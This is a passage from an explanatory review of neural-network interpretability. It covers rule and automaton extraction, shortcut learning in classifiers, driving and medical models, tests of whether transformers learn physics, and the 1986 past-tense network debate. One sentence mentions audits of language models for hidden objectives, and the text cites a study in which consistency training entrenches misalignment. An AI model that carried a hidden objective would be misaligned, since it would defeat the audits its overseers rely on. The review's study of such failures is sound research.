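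Rules can match a network's outputs perfectly but reveal little about how it computes them. The rule "exactly one input is on" matches both exclusive-or networks on the four original inputs, although one network counts the active inputs and the other compares the inputs. Decompositional rules reflect a network's inner workings more closely because they describe individual units. For example, the subset method would extract "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on" from the counting network. But the M-of-N method averages the weights, deletes some of them and retrains the thresholds before extracting rules, so its rules describe an altered copy of the network.

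### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and a finite automaton is a natural way to describe it. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states: no 0 just read, one 0, two 0s, and failure. Reading a 0 moves it to the next state and reading a 1 returns it to the first, but once it reaches failure it stays there.

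*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) describes training networks on example strings and then extracting automata from the trained networks. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes the procedure in detail. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each state unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, which divides the space of possible states for N units into q^N boxes. Eight units give 256 boxes if q is 2 and 6,561 if q is 3.

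The program starts the network in its initial state and feeds it every possible symbol. If a symbol takes the network into a new box, the program adds a state to the automaton. If the network has visited the box before, the program only draws an arrow to the existing state. The first point to enter a box stands for the whole box from then on. The program continues until no new boxes appear, then merges any states that behave identically. Most boxes are never visited, which keeps the search manageable.

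Different values of q can produce different automata, and several may classify all the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles looked for the smallest q that explained the training data. They wanted the automaton closest to the unknown grammar behind the examples, which is a test of accuracy. A different automaton might be closest to the network itself.

An automaton extracted from a network may follow a grammar better than the network does. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight state units on 1,000 strings labelled by a ten-state automaton. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols but 4.61% of strings of 100, because small errors in their states built up as the strings got longer. An automaton's states can't drift in this way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) later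 found that extracted automata sometimes outperformed the networks they came from.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton may come from the boxes rather than the network. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Points in the same box are merely close together, and in some networks close points do not stay close.

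A simple example is a system that starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, it doubles the number and drops the whole part of the result. Its output is A if the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Output | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |
| Starting at 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
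| Output | A | B | A | A | B | B | B |

With ten boxes, both numbers start in the same box, so an automaton that treats each box as a single state must get one of the two sequences wrong. Smaller boxes only postpone the failure, because the gap between the numbers doubles at every step and halving the width of a box adds just one correct step. Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three state units, which he started from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the network's output for some points differed from its output for the rest, and by the fiftieth, the points had spread over the full range of states the network could reach.

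Kolen also argued that the researcher's bias in choosing what to record decides whether a system counts as a finite automaton. An observer watching a white dot on a spinning wheel could write "l" or "r" at regular intervals, depending on whether the dot is on the left or right. The record would consist of runs of r followed by runs of l of nearly equal length. A collection of wheels turning at different speeds produces a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's. If the observer adds a third region in the centre, the language moves to a higher class of complexity, although the wheels have not changed.

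The example of the wheels is less convincing than that of the spreading points. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run. The more complex language appears only when the observer pools many wheels, whereas researchers who extract automata usually study one network at a time. The spreading points raise a problem for a single network only if it has this kind of instability. In the untrained networks of Kolen's other paper, each symbol squeezed the states closer together, so a finite set of boxes loses very little.

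Several researchers therefore tried to make networks behave like automata. Zheng Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth state units with ones that could only be on or off, but kept the smooth version for training. Das and Mozer assumed that each of a network's states is a noisy version of one of a few true states, so they built a network that groups its states during training. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that ordinary networks could become true finite automata if training went on long enough, because their states settled around stable points. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network with suitably chosen weights can keep its states stable.

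These results show that Kolen's problem is avoidable, but anyone given a finished network still has to find out whether it is stable. Kolen did not object to extraction as a way of designing automata. If the engineer plans to discard the network afterwards, it hardly matters whether the automaton describes it.

### Queries, counterexamples and programs

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method that uses the proper definition of a state. It relies on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton through queries. L* puts two strings in different states if adding the same ending to both can make one acceptable and the other unacceptable. In the example about three 0s, "0" and "00" are both acceptable, but adding another 0 makes only the second one unacceptable, so they belong to different states. To find out whether a string is acceptable, the method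 has the trained network classify it.

L* also needs to know whether its automaton is right, and nobody can check every string. Weiss and colleagues built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's state space into boxes, then looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. They ran each of these strings through the network to see which automaton was right. If L*'s automaton was wrong, L* used the string as a counterexample. If the rougher one was wrong, they divided the state space more finely at that point. The boxes therefore help find errors but no longer determine the answer by themselves.

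The search found short strings that networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their training and test data. These errors were among the most useful results, whereas Towell and Shavlik's rules had mostly left out a network's mistakes. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, since both may be wrong about the same string.

In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues extracted computer programs from networks rather than automata. Their method, MIPS, relabels the states of a small recurrent network with whole numbers, tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. It then writes the formula as Python code. To add two binary numbers from right to left, for instance, a network only has to store the carry between columns. The new carry is 1 if at least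 two of three values (the two digits and the old carry) are 1, which is an M-of-N rule. MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write a program. The formulas are short because the tasks have short solutions, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a network whose task has no short solution.

### Rules for language models

Extracting rules from large models was difficult from the start. Mueller and colleagues write that the number of rules grew with the size of the network, until extraction became intractable or the results became too complicated to interpret. Researchers turned to visualisation instead. Barez and colleagues see current research that traces circuits inside language models as a continuation of the early work on automata. However, a circuit usually covers one behaviour, while an automaton was meant to cover the whole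 network.

Dan Friedman and colleagues returned to explicit rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and described individual sparse-autoencoder features rather than the whole model. Under a typical rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely as the next word. An absence rule makes an exception, for instance if the city is Montreal. People who look only at the passages that activate a feature can easily miss such exceptions, because the feature does not activate when they apply.

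For most features, around 100 rules of the first kind were enough to give a good description. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also had absence rules. A hundred rules for one feature is a third as many as the subset method produced for an entire promoter network, and even a small language model has thousands of features.

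## How can one tell whether a network has learned the intended task?

Even a perfect set of extracted rules only describes what a network does. Someone still has to decide whether the network does what its trainers wanted, and according to the evidence objection, good scores don't prove that it does. The best-known illustration is a story about tanks.

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) sets the story in the early days of the perceptron. The army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network also correctly sorted photographs from both sets that were not used in training. To make sure, the researchers took more photographs in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Someone eventually noticed that the original tank photographs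 were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called this a legend, and the essayist Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, concluded that it probably never happened. Nobody cites an original report, and the details vary. In a version from 1998, the tanks appear on the cloudy day. In others, the clue is the angle of the shadows before and after lunch, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In some versions the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War.

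The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a possible origin of the tank story in an email in 2013. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker explain how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen suspects that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose 1964 paper was about recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their group's image processing removed overall brightness, so their system may have been unable to make this mistake.

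### One set of examples, many functions

The argument that the story illustrates doesn't depend on whether the story is true. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that when a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say equally well that it has failed to generalise or that it has been using a different definition of the category all along, which the answer has only now revealed.

Counting shows how much freedom the examples leave. A task with four on-off inputs has 16 possible cases. Each case can have the answer 0 or 1, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible functions. If training covers ten of the cases, 2^6 = 64 functions fit all ten perfectly. For any one of the other six cases, 32 of these functions give the answer 1 and 32 give the answer 0. In general, with n inputs and m different training cases, the number of functions that fit is

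2^(2^n − m).

With 20 inputs and 10,000 examples, the exponent is still more than a million. A learner can therefore generalise only if it prefers some functions to others, a preference called its inductive bias. People have such preferences too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that the number sequences in intelligence tests have more than one possible continuation, but most people agree on which is reasonable.

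They argued that even tens of thousands of examples do not fix a network's many adjustable parameters, and hence do not fix its responses to new inputs. Two networks might agree on every training case but differ completely elsewhere because of their starting weights, the coding of their inputs or the training procedure. However, a network's responses can be fixed even when its parameters are not. For example, swapping the two hidden units of an exclusive-or network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the answer to any input. Still, networks that agree on the training cases can differ elsewhere, as the two exclusive-or networks do when both inputs are 0.3.

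Dreyfus and Dreyfus also complained that the field's few success stories came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on an additional test set. Choosing a network this way inflates its score. Suppose 20 networks each get 80% of cases right in the long run and make their errors independently. On a test of 100 cases, their scores will typically vary by about 4 points, and the best will score around 87%.

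They wrote that a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialisation to generalise in ways people find reasonable. But their argument supports only the weaker claim that a network must generalise as people would on the cases it will encounter.

### Why a held-out test can miss the fault

Researchers usually test a network on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. This detects memorisation, because a network that has only stored its training photographs will do badly on others. But if the held-out photographs come from the same two days as the training photographs, the test cannot show whether the network detects tanks or sunshine.

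| Photograph | Tank detector | Sunshine detector | Present in the army's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | Tank | Tank | Yes |
| No tank, cloudy | No tank | No tank | Yes |
| Tank, cloudy | Tank | No tank | No |
| No tank, sunny | No tank | Tank | No |

Taking a million more photographs on the same two days would not help, since the two informative rows would still be missing.

If the match between weather and tanks is imperfect, the wrong network may even score higher on a held-out test. Suppose a sunshine detector is right on 95% of the test photographs, while a tank detector is right on 90% because some tanks are well hidden. Someone who chooses by test score will pick the sunshine detector. On photographs where the weather has nothing to do with the tanks, the sunshine detector will score 50%, while the tank detector will still score 90%.

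Relying on such a cue is now called shortcut learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes the cues as features that predict the answer in the training data but aren't causally related to the task. It cites work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that training a model to minimise its average error encourages it to rely on these cues, and that the model then fails on the minority of cases where they don't predict the answer.

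*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately produced a shortcut. The researchers filtered restaurant reviews, keeping positive ones that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appeared. The researchers used 4,038 reviews for training and kept 4,279 counter-examples for testing. The counter-examples were needed because every filtered review that mentions ambiance is positive, so testing on more of them could not have revealed the shortcut.

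### Bubbles, boats and roadside grass

Branwen recounts that Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made much the same mistake as the army in the story. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles. In a contest to identify fish, a network did very well at first but failed on the organisers' validation set because it had learned to identify the type of fish from the boat in each photograph.

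Branwen accepts that such errors occur but thinks the tank story exaggerates them. Designers of image networks now routinely standardise brightness and train on altered copies of each picture. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found that a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when they applied it to a different collection of photographs. The drop is serious, but the remaining 36% suggests that the classifier had learned something about cars.

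At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a vehicle from less than five minutes of human driving. It had 960 inputs for a 30 by 32 camera image, four hidden units, and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, everything seemed to go well until one day in 1991, when the vehicle swerved to one side as it approached a bridge and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel. He tested the network on many different images and found that it had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, so it steered incorrectly when the bridge appeared.

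In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) insisted that networks "are not just black boxes". One hidden unit in a network trained on a single-lane road had positive weights from a road-shaped region on the left of the image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn. Networks trained on highways detected lane markings instead. Pomerleau concluded that ALVINN developed filters for image features that correlate with the correct steering direction. The grass fits this description as well as the road does, since both were good guides to steering during training.

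ALVINN learned another shortcut from its own training procedure. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so normal driving would have given the network no examples of how to recover from a mistake. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau describes shifting and rotating each camera image in software to make the vehicle appear off-centre. This left an empty strip at the edge of the image. He initially filled it from the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. It then drove poorly on a real road, where there were no smears.

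Pomerleau changed the software to extend the lines along the road instead. On 100 real images, the average steering error fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2. A network that used the shortcut would have scored well on test images with the original smears.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared the models in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*, and Caruana and colleagues (2015) later described the project's history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A neural network was more accurate than the simpler alternatives. But one of the readable rules that another program learned from the same data was that patients with asthma were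 at lower risk.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on hospital records will correctly learn that asthmatics have half the risk of other patients. If a hospital then sends them home because of this prediction, their risk rises to 20% because they no longer get intensive care.

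Held-out records cannot reveal this fault, even if they come from another hospital that also sends asthmatics to intensive care. Unlike in the tank story, the model's predictions are right for patients who receive the usual treatment, and become wrong only when doctors use them to change that treatment.

The team chose not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they had no way to check the network for similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that adds up separate scores for single features and pairs of features, so a doctor can see the score for asthma and change it.

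### Testing or looking inside

Some researchers reply that thorough testing matters more than being able to interpret a network. The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi told Scientific American that people trust their brains without knowing how they work. On this view, the tank detector's problem can be solved with photographs taken in all kinds of weather, and nobody needs to examine its weights. Critics of the past-tense network also looked at how it handled verbs it had not been trained on, and Pomerleau discovered the role of the grass by varying the images and watching how the network responded.

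This is good advice when researchers know which conditions to vary and can vary them safely. But 20 conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations. Pomerleau found the fault in ALVINN only because he happened to drive towards a bridge, and he still had to work out the cause. In the pneumonia case, the decisive test would have been to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma, which no hospital could do.

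Inspection can reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. Dietterich found the bubbles with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. But someone has to recognise that the cue is misleading. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew asthma was dangerous, but they might well have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test.

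Recent methods combine the two approaches. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest superficial patterns in a classifier's training texts, then checks them by editing texts and observing how the classifier responds. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested an inspection method on recordings with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers had adopted as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the other (the sound of wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Such methods are harder to judge on shortcuts that nobody planted, because there is no list of correct answers. Audits of language models for hidden objectives have the same difficulty.

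### Predicting orbits without a law of force

A network can also predict well without learning the principle its trainers had in mind. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Both accounts can predict where a planet will be next, but only Newton's gives the force.

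In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a few examples of a new task and looked at how it generalised. This approach rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than another on average if any function could have produced the data. How a network generalises from a few examples therefore reveals its inductive bias. They created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on these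 quantities should treat similar physical states alike, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

They then trained it to predict the force. Given the true force at 1% of the points, it made poor predictions for the planets of our solar system. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the planet's mass. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

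Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network, so the different formulas are better evidence that no short law describes its predictions than that it has learned five laws.

The test also gives a puzzling result for the board game Othello. On its measures of whether a transformer treats identical boards alike and different boards differently, training on Othello games brought no improvement over starting from random weights (0.70 against 0.71 on the first measure and 0.62 against 0.84 on the second). Yet the transformer trained on games did much better when it had to learn which player had more pieces, with 96% accuracy against 75%. It must have learned something useful about the board that the test did not detect. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board,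 the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, so the networks had learned enough about the board for their original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used simpler simulated orbits and plain numbers for the coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use:

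| Positions available | Fit of a probe for force (R²) | Fit of a probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

R² is 1 for a perfect fit. Liu and colleagues called the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian. The evidence comes from probes, so it shows what can be decoded from the networks rather than what they use. With two positions, the force is also particularly easy to recover. Over a short time step Δt,

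next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third has nearly everything it needs to calculate the force.

The networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing by test scores would pick the Keplerian network. That is the right choice for predicting familiar orbits but probably the wrong one for a problem that depends on the force.

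### Shortcuts in large models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they supplied 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. The masses are fixed within each system, so Newton's law and one known force are enough to calculate the rest. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining forces were poor. All three models have since been superseded, and five solar systems are too few to support a general conclusion.

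It is also hard to be sure that a test is new to a model trained on vast amounts of text. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent withheld questions. The gap was related to how likely a model was to generate the training examples. A held-out test can detect this only if its questions have stayed out of the training data.

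Models that use other programs as tools can also learn shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful actions, learned to associate tool use with irrelevant cues. An agent may therefore choose the right tool because of such a cue, then use it again when the cue appears but the tool isn't needed. The proposed remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the tool was necessary, which requires a reliable way to judge necessity during training.

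## Did the past-tense network of 1986 learn what it seemed to have learned?

English-speaking children often say "went" correctly, later start saying "goed", and eventually return to "went". Adults don't say "goed", so psychologists took the error as evidence that children work out the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network they had trained that went through a similar sequence, although it contained no statement of any rule. They argued that a rule might only describe what speakers do, and compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another.

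In 1988, Pinker and Prince argued in *On Language and Connectionism* that the network had not mastered the past tense, and that it resembled children mainly because of how its designers had arranged the training.

### Verbs as triples of sounds

The network had 460 input units for the verb's stem, 460 output units for its past tense, and no hidden units. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights. A layer of units shows only which units are on, not the order of the sounds in a word. To keep some of the order, Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples, an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # for the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#.

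Giving every possible triple of sounds its own unit would have required more than 40,000 units in each layer, and p would have been no more similar to b than to a vowel. So Rumelhart and McClelland described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate for b but not for p), and gave each unit a triple of features. One unit came on for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth, such as k and m. They also "blurred" the code by switching on most of the units that matched a triple's middle feature and one of its neighbours. This overlap, a form of coarse coding, helped the network to generalise.

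Training used the perceptron rule, which is older and simpler than backpropagation. If an output unit was wrongly off, the weights from all active inputs rose by 1, and if it was wrongly on, they fell by 1.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a smaller network to show how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. It had eight inputs and eight outputs, and each input pattern switched on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The exception was 1-4-7, which had to stay the same. Output unit 7 can get all 18 patterns right if it comes on when

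a₁ + a₄ + 2a₈ > 1.5,

where each a is 1 if that input is on and 0 otherwise. Input 8 is enough by itself, as the rule requires. Inputs 1 and 4 are enough only when both are on, which takes care of the exception.

They first trained this network on the exception and one regular pattern, until each output unit was right nearly 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it treated the exception as regular, and after 40 it was still wrong more often than not. After 500 it was nearly always right.

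### From ten verbs to 420

The full network followed the same course. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten sweeps. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 sweeps. By the end it made almost no errors on them.

The dip came as soon as training included the new verbs. For about 20 sweeps, the network produced forms such as "gived" more strongly than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs, before the correct forms recovered. The network also resembled children in ways that its designers had not planned. Like preschool children, it tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged. Verbs like "blow" were among those that both the network and children regularised most. Pinker and Prince called the network a "tour de force" and wished that other theories of language learning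 made such precise predictions.

### What caused the dip?

Regular verbs made up 20% of the network's vocabulary before the change and 80% after it. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this was more abrupt than real learning, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some stage. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, and the share did not rise consistently before the children began to make errors like "goed".

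Plural nouns provide even better evidence. Only 4 of the 25 most common countable nouns for concrete things have irregular plurals, so children never go through a period when most of the plurals they know are irregular. Yet in the recordings, a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", and a girl called Sarah said "feet" 18 times before she did. A sudden arrival of regular nouns therefore cannot be the cause of the dip in plurals.

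This is a strong objection to the network as an explanation of what children do, but it doesn't show that rules are the right explanation, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Pinker and Prince themselves sketched a program in which candidate rules gain strength with each example and compete to produce an answer. Like the network, it could go from "spoke" to "speaked" as its vocabulary grew, so deciding between the two accounts requires a case where their predictions differ.

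In one such case, the network produced the error "ated" by blending "ate" with "eated". Pinker and Prince argued that children instead mistake "ate" for the stem and add -ed to it. If so, children should sometimes add other endings to past-tense forms, and they do, as in "wenting" and "thoughting". An experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj also supports their explanation, because errors like "ated" almost disappeared when children were given the correct stem.

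Pinker and Prince were less fair to another prediction. The network sometimes added the ending twice, as in "dripted", and Rumelhart and McClelland predicted that people would do this more often with stems ending in p or k. Pinker and Prince counted the prediction as a failure because the recordings also contained "tieded" and "buyded". But five of the seven verbs they list end in p or k (rope, stop, like, pick and make). That fits the prediction as Rumelhart and McClelland worded it, though seven examples are too few to confirm it.

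### Verbs the network had never met

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the trained network on 86 new verbs, 72 regular and 14 irregular. It got over 90% of the output features right overall, and almost 85% for the irregular verbs. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because an output with 90% of its 460 features right still has 46 wrong, about as many as the word "came" switches on before blurring.

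Whole words are a better test. Rumelhart and McClelland used a separate procedure to assemble the features into words and gave each candidate word a strength between 0 and 1. They considered only candidates that reached 0.2. For the regular verbs, the results were:

| Words that reached 0.2 | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct past tense | 48 |
| The correct past tense and at least one wrong form | 12 |
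| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasised that the correct form was among the network's answers for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any answer. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72 verbs. The counts differ mainly because Pinker and Prince treated the 12 verbs with both right and wrong answers as failures. For "mail", for example, the network produced "mailed" and "membled", and for "tour" it produced "toured" and "toureder". It produced no answer for "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" or "glare".

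In their defence, Rumelhart and McClelland cited a 1958 study by Jean Berko in which young children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children and that every adult knows the past tense of "soak". Rumelhart and McClelland also conceded that people were unlikely to make some kinds of error that the network made, such as "membled".

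Pinker and Prince blamed the fact that nothing in the network stood for "any stem". The rule "stem plus -ed" applies whatever sounds the stem contains, but the network had only links between particular sound features, and a new verb could activate too few links or conflicting ones. Still, the network had learned more than a list. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", and it never gave a new regular verb the wrong one of the three -ed sounds (as in "walked", "jogged" and "melted").

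### What the sound code supplied

The code had serious faults. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"). Both break down into the same five triples, so the code represented them identically. It also made some unnatural rules easy to learn. To reverse a word, as in turning "pit" into "tip", the network only had to link each triple to its mirror image, which was as easy as copying the word unchanged. No known language uses reversal to mark a grammatical distinction. Because the network received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

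In another 1988 critique, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that the designers had built into the code some of the regularities they credited to learning. The features came from phonology, the study of sound patterns in language. The blurring varied a sound's neighbours but never the sound itself, and Pinker and Prince credit Lachter and Bever with showing that this partly restored the single speech sound as a unit. The code therefore fit some patterns poorly and made others easier to learn.

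Pinker and Prince adapted an example from the linguist Morris Halle that can separate the two contributions. If English had a verb "to Bach", with the German *ch*, speakers would pronounce its past tense with a final t rather than a d, although no existing English word contains the *ch* sound. A network could learn from ordinary verbs that t follows the voiceless sounds p, k and s.

| Input code | What training strengthens | Ending for "Bach" |
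|---|---|---|
| One unit for each sound | Separate links from p, k and s to t | No preference, because the unit for *ch* has never been active |
| Units for features of sounds | A link from "voiceless" to t | t, because *ch* is voiceless |

Training makes the links in both networks, but whether those links apply to *ch* depends only on the designer's choice of code. Rumelhart and McClelland recognised the general point, writing that the network could not generalise at all if the codes for different verbs did not overlap. The example means that a network's success on new words does not come entirely from training. It does not favour rules over networks, because rule-based theories usually assume the same features.

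To test this, a researcher has to train the same network with different codes and see which generalisations survive. Kolen's comparison with an untrained network would not reveal it, because the past-tense network started with every weight at zero and so its answers before training were no better than chance under any code.

### Replies from networks with hidden units

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, responded to both critiques with a revised network that had hidden units and a new sound code. As the title suggests, they thought that the faults of one network need not be faults of the whole approach. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman also trained networks with hidden units, at first on a fixed vocabulary and later on one that grew gradually. The networks still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, so such errors don't require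 a sudden increase in regular verbs.

Better networks did not settle whether people learn the past tense the way networks do. In a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince wrote that this was their question, and that they had never claimed such networks were unable in principle to learn the past tense. Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists had to choose between simple networks, which make interesting predictions that may turn out to be false, and networks that can learn anything, which explain nothing without the rules they happen to implement. For example, a network that could learn to reverse words just as easily would not explain why languages never do so. But an unrestricted system of rules has the same problem, so both sides need to explain why some patterns are easier to learn than others.

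McClelland and Patterson later argued that a symbolic rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. They concluded that the observations match the network's predictions. Gradual learning is weak evidence against rules, though, because the candidate rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch also gained strength gradually. Sensitivity to sound and meaning is harder to reconcile with a rule that applies to any stem.

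Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won, but they thought the debate had shifted attention from abstract descriptions of linguistic knowledge to the statistics of the language people hear.

### Rules and analogies in newer models

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the dispute with an encoder-decoder, a pair of recurrent networks, one that reads the stem and one that produces the past tense one symbol at a time. It does not need triples. It learned nearly all its training verbs and handled new regular verbs well, so Pinker and Prince's complaint about poor performance no longer applies to networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the encoder-decoder's answers for invented verbs resembled people's.

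Maria Corkery and colleagues tested that resemblance in 2019 by training the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. Its agreement with human answers varied from run to run. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant, the model matched people less well than an older rule-based model did. The 1986 results are open to a similar doubt because Rumelhart and McClelland reported a single long run.

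Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large language model forms new words by rule or by analogy with words it has seen. They studied how GPT-J, a model from 2021, turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, so a rule and an analogy predict the same ending. Adjectives in -ive and -ous vary, which makes them a better test. The researchers fitted a rule-based model and an analogical model to GPT-J's training data, then compared both models' predictions for invented adjectives with GPT-J's.

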